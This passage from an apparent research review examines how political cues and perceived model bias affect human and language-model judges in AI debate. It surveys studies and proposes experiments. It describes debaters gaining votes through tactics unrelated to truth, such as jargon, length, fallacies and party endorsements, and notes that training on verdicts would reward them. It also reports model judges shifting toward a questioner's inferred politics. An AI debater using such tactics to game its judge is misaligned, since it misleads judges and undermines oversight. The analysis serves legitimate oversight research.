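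Later models show a similar pattern. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans how much they approved of answers on 20 contested issues, again without naming the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval of GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 among people on the more liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the more conservative side. The liberal side also gave higher approval to answers from Claude, Gemini and Llama, while both sides approved of Grok's about equally. According to The Decoder, a Washington Post investigation of six chatbots found that most leaned left, but Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both political perspectives in 93% of cases.

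Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance. Readers then saw less slant, and the change was greatest among Republicans. Harrison describes a neutral answer on the death penalty that gave strong arguments from both sides and concluded that there was no consensus. AI debate can't use this remedy, because each debater has to argue for one side. Having a language model screen the transcript for slant may not work either. Grimmer told Fox Business that models could write more neutrally on request but couldn't assess bias the way the human readers did.

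All these ratings are of anonymous text, and people's beliefs about a named model can be quite different. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a later round of ratings, from late summer 2025, in which raters judged Grok's answers the most left-leaning of the major models. Yet *@Grok Is This True?*, an analysis of fact-checking requests on the social network X, reports that the people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats.

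The same work includes an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Their responses to a fact-check divided along party lines when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity, another chatbot. A model's name can therefore act as a party cue, and it may signal the opposite political slant from the model's prose. An organiser could withhold the name, but a judge who knows she is reading an AI's writing may still assume the AI leans left.

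### Telling people that ChatGPT favours the other party

Beliefs about slant matter for debate only if they change how much people are persuaded. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison tested whether they do by varying what 2,144 Americans read before a conversation with ChatGPT. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, had three rounds to talk them out of it.

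A control group read nothing beforehand. A second group read that AI systems can be biased, without being told in which direction. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats about conservative ones. The strongest version added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans learned that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photo of him with Trump.

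In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The milder partisan warning made this drop 23% smaller (0.93 points; 95% interval 9 to 35%), and the strong one made it 28% smaller (0.86 points; 16 to 40%). A warning that did not specify a direction of bias made no detectable difference. This suggests that a general notice that AI can be biased would probably not change how a debate judge responds, but naming a party might.

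The warning had a larger effect on complete changes of mind. In the control group, 34.4% of people went from at least moderate agreement with the belief to no agreement, or to the economists' view. After the strong warning, 22.1% did, a drop of more than a third. This drop may be a better guide to lost votes than the 28%, because a debate verdict is a choice between two answers.

In the control group, Republicans, whose president had issued an order against "woke AI", were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warnings nearly closed this gap, and their effect on persuasion did not differ significantly between the parties. The effect also did not vary detectably with how strongly people identified with their party or how much they trusted AI. Everything the participants read about Altman was true, which shows how easily the same company can be made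 to look like either party's opponent. In public debate, according to Brookings, conservatives object to the chatbots' views and liberals to the executives' closeness to the Trump administration.

### Arguing back

People who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they were more dismissive. To compare argumentativeness and dismissiveness, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another language model read the transcripts in pairs and pick the person who showed more of each. The pattern suggests that people did not use the warning as a reason to stop listening, since they should then have written less or dismissed ChatGPT's points.

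DiGiuseppe and Robison read this as motivated resistance, which fits it better than disengagement does. But reasonable caution about a slanted source could produce the same result. To tell caution from partisan loyalty, researchers would have to vary the quality of ChatGPT's arguments. Strong arguments should still persuade a cautious person, but a loyal partisan would resist them too. In a debate, neither a cautious judge nor a partisan one needs to come up with her own objections, because the opposing debater supplies them.

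The warning was also unusually explicit. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave no warning when they had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss political topics and a city budget with versions of GPT-3.5 that had hidden liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. People mostly moved towards the model's side even when it was not their own. For example, Democrats who worked with the conservative version moved money from education and welfare to veterans and public safety.

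About 54% of the participants given a biased model noticed the bias, and it seemed to influence them as much as it did those who didn't notice. This comparison is weak because the sample was small and participants weren't randomly assigned to notice. Still, noticing a slant in the text may protect a judge less than being told about it beforehand.

DiGiuseppe and Robison used one model and six economic topics, and ChatGPT defended an expert consensus on each. They also had no group that read that ChatGPT was biased towards their own party, so they couldn't test whether seeming to be an ally helps an AI as much as seeming to be an opponent hurts it. In *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?*, Messer (2025) partly answers this with three experiments on 513 people. Those who thought an AI's output matched their politics were more willing to rely on it and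 took the match as a sign of objectivity. However, the outcomes included letting the AI use sensitive functions on their phones, which is quite different from accepting its argument about a permit bill.

### When both debaters are copies of one model

AI debates often use the same model on both sides. A Republican judge who thinks the model is liberal might distrust both debaters, or only the one arguing for the side she thinks the model is biased toward.

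Let b be the judges' average support for permits before the debate, on the seven-point scale. The case for permits would raise it by F and the case against would lower it by A if the judges trusted the model. Distrust reduces these effects to fractions f and a of their full size, so average support after the debate is

b + fF − aA.

Borrowing the 28% loss from the ChatGPT experiment, distrust of both debaters makes f and a both 0.72. If the judges think the model favours permits and distrust only that side, f is 0.72 and a stays at 1. With the spread of 1.5 points used earlier, two invented debates come out as follows:

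| Debate | No distrust | Distrust of both debaters | Distrust of the pro-permit debater only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges start at 4.0, and each case moves them by 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 43% |
| Judges start at 3.4, the case for permits moves them by 1.5 and the case against by 0.6 | 58% | 51% | 47% |

*Share of judges voting for permits.*

Distrust of both debaters cancels out only when their cases are equally strong. Otherwise it keeps judges closer to their initial opinions, which helps the debater with the weaker case. In the second debate, distrust of both debaters removes most of the lead that permits had gained from better arguments. Distrust of one side reduces the vote for permits in both debates and reverses the majority in the second.

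The ChatGPT experiment gives some support to the idea that distrust would fall on both sides. A Republican who supports rent control disagrees with her party's usual position, so ChatGPT was arguing for the Republican side when it tried to change her mind. If people distrusted a liberal model only when it defended liberal positions, the warning shouldn't have affected her. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warning's effect persisted whether or not the mistaken belief matched the participant's party. Participants may not have known which party held which position, though, and none of them heard the same model argue both sides.

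There is also some evidence that people sometimes distrust chatbots that seem politically distant from them. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Language Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans check political headlines with chatbots limited to left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets. In the first of two experiments, everyone used both chatbots. When a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in the headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and the chatbot's politics usually made little difference. But when the headline was distant from the reader's politics, trust rose less if the chatbot also seemed distant than if it seemed closer to the middle. An example is a left-leaning chatbot telling a Republican that good news for Democrats is true.

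However, a left-leaning chatbot also helps its supposed side when it tells a Republican that a headline favourable to her party is false, and He and colleagues found no similar discount in that case. Politically distant chatbots also had no noticeable advantage when they confirmed headlines that suited the reader, although an unlikely messenger might. We therefore shouldn't expect the copy arguing against permits to get extra credit for seeming to contradict a liberal model.

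A judge could have a more sophisticated reason to treat the two copies differently. If the model prefers permits, it might argue against them half-heartedly, and she might allow for that by giving the case against permits extra weight. The approval ratings collected by Stray and colleagues offer little support for this suspicion. They had GPT-5.4 write one-sided answers for each side of an issue:

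| Answer written for | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| The conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The two sides were almost equally satisfied with the case the model made for them, at least when they didn't know which model had written it. These approval ratings don't measure persuasion, but they are a useful baseline for testing the effect of revealing the model's name.

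A debater might also bring up political slant by writing that its opponent "was trained on left-leaning sources". The remark is equally true of the debater making it. If it makes judges distrust both debaters, it helps the one that is losing the argument, and training would reward its use in such debates. If it makes judges distrust only the case for permits, the debater arguing against permits benefits from using it in every debate.

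No experiment appears to have measured either kind of distrust in a debate. Researchers could record Republican and Democratic judges' opinions on permits, then give them all the same transcript, written by one model. One group would be told nothing about the model, a second that it leans towards their own party, and a third that it leans towards the other party. Half of the second and third groups would also be told that the model usually favours permits, and the other half that it usually opposes them. If judges distrust both debaters, the vote should be the same in both halves. If they distrust only the side they think the model prefers, permits should lose votes among judges told that the model favours permits and gain votes among those told that it opposes them.

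## What AI debate experiments show about judges' prior beliefs and debaters' tactics

No published AI debate experiment appears to have measured how adding or changing a party cue affects the verdict. Three studies come close. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had Republican, Democratic and neutral AI agents debate, but it measured the agents' attitudes rather than which side won. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), some people debated a version of GPT-4 that knew their political affiliation, but the person GPT-4 had to persuade was also its opponent. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) varied a simulated user's politics separately from the position the user defended. A test of party cues needs that separation, but the language model in this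 study argued with the user instead of judging two debaters.

The evidence from AI debates is therefore indirect. It bears on whether judges hold on to what they believed before the debate and whether debaters can win votes with something irrelevant to the answer. Together, these would determine how well a party cue works.

### COVID-19 claims and sceptical judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges decided whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter the air less well than surgical ones. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and the judge could question both. In consultancy, a single copy argued for the right answer half the time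 and the wrong answer otherwise.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

*Share of correct judgments before and after.*

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Final accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but only the first difference was significant. The gap was wider for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy hurt their accuracy so much. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they switched 60% of the time.

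Views on COVID-19 divided Americans partly along party lines, so this is the closest any of the human experiments comes to a partisan question. But the two groups barely differed on the claims they judged, with 64.2% and 62.0% correct before the debates. Someone who distrusts masks can still believe, for example, that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well debate works on a judge whose loyalties strongly favor the wrong answer.

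Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may also come from using more careful judges who had already practised. All the judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

Rahman and colleagues also had two language models classify the debaters' tactics. The debaters mostly cited conflicting evidence, and they rarely built rapport, encouraged empathy or told stories. That is mildly reassuring, since they had been told that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". But they had also been told that the quality of evidence was crucial, they knew nothing about the human judges, and they had not been trained on verdicts. A debater rewarded over thousands of debates might find uses for rapport that GPT-4o never tried.

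### Judges who start out wrong

In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues made sure that many judges began with a mistaken belief by choosing ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They first asked each judge a general question, such as whether humans had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The judge then read a debate on a narrower point, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research and gave up. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will tend to choose the second answer, which is false.

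| Judge's general belief | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Mistaken | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

*Share of judges choosing the true statement before and after.*

Of the 92 judges who read a debate, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one and 4 switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 of 80 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one. The overall gain from debate was significant, but neither group's gain was significant by itself. Judges' final accuracy was about 9 points higher with debate than with consultancy, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups this small.

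Judges who began with a mistaken general belief improved the most, yet more than half of them still chose the false statement after reading the debate. These judges had no obvious reason to care about supersonic aircraft, whereas a Republican who thinks of permits as red tape may hold on to that view more firmly because her party and neighbours share it. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics partly because people who know a subject are more likely to favour information that supports their existing views. The debaters also had no chance to tailor their messages to the judges' beliefs.

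Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. A Republican judge who hears about her party's endorsement from a lone consultant might similarly become more confident in her view without learning anything about the bill.

Combining judges' votes helped. When the researchers sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three, the share of groups with a correct majority rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In a separate condition, judges discussed the question with each other after reading the debate, which made them more confident but no more accurate.

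Voting may be less helpful against a party cue, because members of the same party are likely to respond in the same direction. If an endorsement raises each Republican judge's chance of supporting permits from 50% to 58%, the chance that at least two out of three independent Republican judges support permits rises to

3(0.58)² − 2(0.58)³ ≈ 0.62.

The vote increased the effect from 8 points to 12. A panel with members of both parties would reduce the effect if the endorsement put Democrats off, but not if they ignored it.

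### Verdicts on the wrong suspect

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows more directly that debaters can win votes with material irrelevant to the answer. Judges read debates about detective stories and decided which of two suspects was guilty. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent person. Judges earned an extra 50 cents for the right answer.

The researchers tested four tactics: dwelling on information the judge had already seen to anchor her view, using logical fallacies, adding jargon, and writing more. For each of four stories, they wrote one ordinary debate and versions in which one side used a tactic. They mirrored these versions, so that sometimes the debater accusing the culprit used the tactic and sometimes the debater accusing the innocent suspect did. This separates the effect of the tactic from the strength of the case.

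Judges chose the side that spoke first 67% of the time when that side used a tactic, and 50% of the time when its opponent did. Half of this difference is the shift towards the side using the tactic, which the researchers estimated with a statistical model at 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The experiment therefore supports the view that judges are vulnerable to such tactics in general, but it doesn't show which ones are effective.

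Two features of the design probably make 8.6 points too high an estimate for a typical attempt. The researchers first tried each manipulated debate on six language models. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the tactic and none moved away, and otherwise rewrote it. This selection is partly realistic, because a debater trained on verdicts would also keep whatever worked. The second feature is harder to justify. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the jargon or the fallacy. An opponent in a real debate could reply to a party endorsement.

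A debater might weaken an opponent's tactic by exposing it. The 30% of judges who correctly identified the side using a tactic chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, and judges may be more likely to call a side biased when they have just rejected it. To test whether exposing a tactic weakens it, researchers would have to randomise whether the opponent does so.

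### Choosing the side the judge will like

A debater allowed to choose its own side can appeal to a judge by picking the side the judge is likely to favour. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this on questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four language models each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which all four gave stable answers. They then asked each model which side it wanted to defend in front of a judge whose described outlook conflicted with the model's own answer. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who sympathised with vigilantes.

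The models rarely abandoned their earlier answers without a description of the judge, but did so significantly more often when they had one. They had been told to convince the judge, so switching may simply have been a sensible way to follow instructions. Training a debater on judges' verdicts would give it the same goal.

The experiment can't show whether switching sides wins debates, because the language model acting as judge was told to be objective and did not take on the described outlook. Debaters did better with this judge when they defended their own earlier answers. That might mean models argue more convincingly for what they believe, as the researchers suggest, but the judge may also have shared the debaters' views. It tended to give the same answer to a question in about 85% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing.

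The finding complicates the original proposal for AI debate, in which debaters choose their own answers. If both debaters know that the judge is a rural Republican and expect her to dislike permits, they could both argue against permits, and she would hear no case for permits. Assigning the sides prevents this, and so does hiding the judge's identity, as long as the debaters can't guess it.

### How accuracy and manipulation can coexist

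Debate can correct mistaken beliefs on average and still reward a tactic unrelated to the truth. The two results can be put together in a rough calculation. Suppose debate leaves 57.6% of judges with the true answer, as in the experiment on unfamiliar technology, and a tactic moves 8.6% of verdicts towards whoever uses it, as in the detective debates. If the tactic cancels out when both sides use it, the possible outcomes are:

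| Who uses the tactic | Judges choosing the true answer |
|---|---|
| Neither debater, or both | 57.6% |
| Only the debater with the true answer | 66.2% |
| Only the debater with the false answer | 49.0% |

Each debater gains 8.6 points by using the tactic, whatever its opponent does, so training would teach both to use it. Accuracy would stay at 57.6%, which would also be the average in an experiment that gave each side the tactic equally often. Researchers who measured only accuracy could therefore conclude that nothing was wrong.

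In another part of the COVID-19 study, knowing the judge's politics seemed to make little difference. When Rahman and colleagues gave both debaters a description of each simulated judge, including the judge's politics, and told them to use it, the judges were right 78.5% of the time, against 77.3% when the debaters had no description. Any advantage from the description could have cancelled out because both debaters had it.

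An endorsement is unlikely to cancel out in this way. Any debater can write at length or use jargon, but if the state Republican Party has endorsed the permit bill, only one side can cite that endorsement. The opponent can cite a dissenting Republican or another organisation, but that may persuade judges less. If the party backs the worse answer, accuracy would fall to 49.0%. In the technology experiment, 41.3% of judges had the right answer before the debate, so debate would still improve accuracy, but by about 8 points instead of 16. If the party usually backs the better answer, its endorsements would raise average accuracy.

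The endorsement is also true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a protocol can ensure that every report is accurate and still not control what else the transcript conveys. A debater can choose true evidence because of the interpretation it invites.

### Testing an endorsement on both sides

Researchers could adapt the mirrored design to party cues. They would write a debate about a permit bill in an invented state and make three versions. In the first, the debater arguing for permits adds that the state Republican Party has endorsed the bill. In the second, the opposing debater adds that the party opposes the bill. In the third, the baseline, a neutral sentence of the same length replaces the cue. Each Republican or Democratic judge would read one version, chosen at random.

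Let X be 1 when the cue helps the case for permits, −1 when it helps the case against, and 0 in the baseline. Let G be 1 for Republican judges and −1 for Democrats. The researchers would then estimate

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + γG + βX + δXG,

where P is the probability that a judge votes for permits. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which Liu and colleagues also used. In their model, the right side was just α + βX, because they had no reason to expect two kinds of judge to react differently.

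The Republican cue shifts Republicans by β + δ and Democrats by β − δ. If it repels Democrats as much as it attracts Republicans, β is zero. If it has no effect on Democrats, as with Donald Trump's positions in Barber and Pope's experiment, β equals δ. Only in the second case could a debater gain from the cue without knowing who is judging. The researchers would have to repeat the whole experiment with a Democratic endorsement, because the two parties' cues may work differently.

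The opponent should get a chance to respond to the endorsement. One set of debates could keep the opponent's speeches fixed, as in the detective experiment, to measure how strongly the cue affects judges. Another could let the opponent write a new reply after seeing the endorsement, to measure how much of that effect remains.

Liu and colleagues found that judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But each story used only one speaking order, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and the culprits may have been easier to spot in the first pair. Running every permit debate in both orders would avoid this problem.

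The experiment would have to be larger than the study it is modeled on. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift among Republican judges in a close debate, researchers would need about 390 Republicans for each of the two versions with a cue. An equal number of Democrats would bring the total to nearly 1,600, not counting judges for the baseline, the Democratic endorsement or the versions with a reply. Researchers should also spread the judges over many policy questions.

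### Measuring bias without a right answer

This experiment could show that an endorsement changes verdicts, but not that the change is a mistake, because a judge who follows an endorsement might be reasoning well. Being swayed by jargon, by contrast, is a mistake because jargon is no evidence of who committed a crime.

Carro and colleagues left politically polarised topics out of their 2026 experiment because, they say, a debate might change people's beliefs on such a topic without improving their judgment. They add that studying such debates would require other measures, such as bias and fairness.

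A 2025 experiment used questions without agreed answers and counted how often each debater won. But winning is a poor measure of an argument's quality. The researchers also asked a different language model to compare pairs of arguments by the same debater, without saying which one matched the debater's own view. Debaters had won more often when arguing for their own view, but the model tended to rate their arguments against it as clearer and more relevant.

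Researchers could instead compare verdicts with the range of answers people give. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) does this for language models judging ambiguous questions, using a statistic that measures how far the distribution of the models' answers differs from that of people's answers. This would flag a panel that voted unanimously on an issue that divides the public. But it treats existing opinion as the standard, and a good debate should sometimes change opinion. If voters learn that they might have to pay for stranded power lines, more of them may reasonably support permits.

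A better measure for party cues would build on the highway test and vary how much evidence the endorsement provides. Some judges could read that the party endorsed the bill after studying how data centres had affected rural electricity bills, and others that it did so in exchange for votes on a highway.

Suppose Republican judges move 8 points towards permits after the first endorsement and 5 after the second. The 5 points are the best estimate of how far the party's name sways them when it carries almost no information about the bill. The estimate could be too high, since a judge might reasonably think her party wouldn't back a truly harmful law as part of a trade. Researchers could check this by asking judges what they expect the bill to do. If the highway deal doesn't change those expectations from the baseline but still shifts their votes, the judges are probably not treating the endorsement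 as evidence about the bill.

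## Whether language models acting as judges follow party labels

Most of the evidence so far concerns human judges, but training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters with a smaller Gemini model giving every verdict, and they never updated that judge. They think AI developers may naturally come to use older models this way to train newer ones, including on tasks that involve value judgments.

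Among human judges, an endorsement that wins over Republicans may lose as many Democrats, but when one language model judges every debate, no second group offsets its reaction. Suppose the model gives the case for permits four of its eight votes, or five when the transcript mentions the endorsement. Mentioning it raises the debater's reward from 0.5 to 0.625, so the debater learns to mention it. If the endorsement loses a vote instead, the debater learns to leave it out and its opponent learns to bring it up. Either way, training has changed how the debaters use the endorsement before any person reads a debate.

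### The same text under different names

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (*Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, 2024) had four models, including GPT-4o, rate 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos as positive, neutral or negative about immigration. The models saw each statement without a party name and with each of four party names. The Greens' name made a "positive" rating 13.9 percentage points more likely, and the far-right Freedom Party's name made a "negative" rating 17.2 points more likely. Human coders in the original experiment reacted only to those two parties, while the models also reacted to the two nearer the centre.

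This task was to interpret a statement, not to judge whether it was right. A promise of "objective" immigration policy probably means a stricter policy when it comes from the Freedom Party, so part of the shift may be sensible inference.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, measured approval instead. Four models rated two technical proposals, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks, from 0 to 100. Only the foreign power supporting the proposal changed:

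| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat, asked for reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

*Average approval over both proposals.*

Replacing American with Chinese support lowered a proposal's average score by 14 points with GPT-5 and 35 with Gemini. Both drops are larger than the effect that reversing the parties' positions had on Bullock's readers. But each of Chupilkin's averages comes from only 20 runs. The models' written reasons also mentioned surveillance and data security, which are fair concerns about a customs platform backed by a rival state. A state Republican or Democratic party's support for a permit bill raises no such concern, so the effect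 of a party label could be much smaller.

DeepSeek barely distinguished between the four powers when it gave only a number, but marked China and Russia down heavily when it also had to explain its score. Asking for an explanation reduced Gemini's penalties. An organiser who asks a judge for reasons to make it more careful may therefore change its bias, and a test that asks only for a number wouldn't reveal the change.

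The name attached to a statement can affect how a language model judges it, even when nobody endorses a policy. For *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. The four models then rated their agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and the others attributed the statement either to a person, sometimes with a nationality, or to a language model.

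When the statements had no stated source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, at 6.2 points across all topics and 24.4 points on international politics. On international politics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by only 2.6. The average effect can thus be modest even when the effect is large on topics where the speaker's identity seems relevant, and party often seems relevant on policy questions.

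In one of their examples, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the statement was attributed to "a person from China" instead of "a person". The model explained that a Chinese person should support the One-China Principle. By Calvert's reasoning, a speaker who departs from the expected position deserves extra attention, but the model treated the departure as a mistake. This is a single case on an unusually sensitive subject for a Chinese model. But if other judges react similarly, quoting a Republican commissioner who breaks with his party could hurt a debater during training, even though such speakers seemed to gain credibility with people.

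A claim that most people agree may have less influence. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested such claims on several language models acting as judges. It reported a robustness rate, which measures how consistently a judge keeps its verdict when a cue appears. The median rate for the 2026 models was 0.93 when the claimed majority was 60% and 0.89 when it was 90%. A claim like "Most rural Republicans support permits" also names a group, which might make it more or less effective.

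A judge may favour one side before it sees any label. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found that models scored a bare assertion that matched their trained beliefs above a well-made argument against it, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. If a judge mostly rules for one side, the cause could therefore be its existing view of the topic rather than a party cue.

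### A judge that responds to the questioner

The party cue can also come from the person asking for the verdict. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard tests of political leaning. They checked whether each model's answers to 500 survey questions that strongly divide Americans by party were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. Some prompts began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

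| Questioner | Share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No stated politics | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

*Ranges across the six models.*

On the main measure, which compares whole distributions of answers, the Republican questioner moved the models about eight times as far as the Democratic one. This must be partly because models already close to Democrats had little room to move closer. Törnberg and Schimmel support this explanation by showing that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right. But they had only six models, and each model's shift is measured from its starting position, which can create a correlation by itself.

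In a follow-up on 30 questions, they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. The models picked the Democratic-leaning answer 75% of the time when the questioner had stated no politics, 87% when the questioner was a progressive Democrat, and 19% when the questioner was a conservative Republican. A prompt that states no politics may therefore already work like a mild Democratic cue.

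A debater who writes "as a fellow Republican" might influence a model judge much less than the same party label would if it described the person asking for the judgment. An organiser could cause the larger effect by accident. For example, telling the judge that a Republican county board requested the debate might shift its verdict before the debate starts. A debater could try to produce the same shift by describing whom the decision is for.

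Researchers could test a model judge for these effects before training begins. The mirrored permit experiment would be much cheaper to run on a model than on people, and it should give the judge the exact instructions it will have in training.

### Names and content with partisan personas

An organiser might instead give the judges personas so that a panel of models resembles the public. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) studied how such personas respond to political names. They collected 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties: Pedro Sánchez (centre-left), Alberto Núñez Feijóo (centre-right) and Santiago Abascal (radical right). They removed the leaders' and parties' names, then had the open model gpt-oss-20b read each post as 300 different personas.

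Each persona evaluated every post without an author and under all three leaders' names, whoever had really written it. The personas had biographies and moral or cultural values but no stated ideology. In a separate question, the researchers asked each one to place itself between left and right. Because the text never changed, any difference from the anonymous version is the effect of the name:

| Personas | Sánchez's name | Feijóo's name | Abascal's name |
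|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Centre | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Right | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| All | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.19 |

*Change in support on a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support).*

Adding a politician's name mainly reduced the personas' support. On corruption, every name had this effect. On other topics, the name of the leader closest to the persona usually made little difference, while a rival's name lowered support. A debater facing such a judge would gain little by citing a politician the judge supports, but might gain more by pointing out that a politician the judge dislikes shares its opponent's position.

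The content of the posts mattered more than the names. When no author was named, support averaged 0.47 for Sánchez's posts, 0.28 for Feijóo's and −0.35 for Abascal's. The gap of 0.82 between Sánchez's and Abascal's posts is over four times the average effect of Abascal's name.

That comparison probably overstates the effect of content. More than half of Abascal's posts were about corruption, compared with about 5% of Sánchez's, and the personas responded coolly even to anonymous posts on that topic. The model may also have recognised some authors from their views, since a post written on behalf of the government could only be Sánchez's. If so, part of the apparent effect of content could be a response to the speaker.

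*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) used much simpler personas. Six small open models played a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse a text. Some texts were tweets about the Russia-Ukraine war, and others were passages from news articles. Half of each set used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear and prejudice.

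| Text | Typical user | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets without these techniques | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.43 |
| Tweets with them | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.43 |
| News without these techniques | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| News with them | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.55 |

*Average endorsement, estimated from a statistical model.*

The left-leaning and right-leaning personas were only 0.08 points apart on plain tweets but 1.02 points apart on tweets with persuasion techniques. In news, the gap grew from 0.24 to 0.52. The techniques may not have caused these increases, because the researchers compared different texts rather than two versions of the same one. Tweets with slogans may also have taken different positions on the war than plain tweets did.

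The persona in a judge's instructions could determine which style of argument training rewards. For example, loaded wording might lose votes from a judge told to act as a typical user but not from one told to act as a right-leaning user. Tam's finding that a small model contains a partisan direction makes it plausible that a short instruction could have this broad an effect.

### Default judges and judges with a given belief

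Carro and colleagues had models judge debates in their experiments on unfamiliar technology. Some judges were given instructions stating a correct or mistaken general belief about the topic, and others were given no belief. Yeste, Antelmi and their colleagues did not have models judge debates.

| Judge | No belief given | Mistaken belief given |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
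| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

*Share of correct verdicts before and after the debate.*

Among the default judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant. When given a mistaken belief, Claude and GPT-5.2 moved further from the truth after reading both sides, whereas people who began with a mistaken belief improved. A model may treat the belief in its instructions as part of a role it has to maintain, while a person has no such instruction and can drop the belief when the evidence is good. Gemini improved, so models don't always keep to the role.

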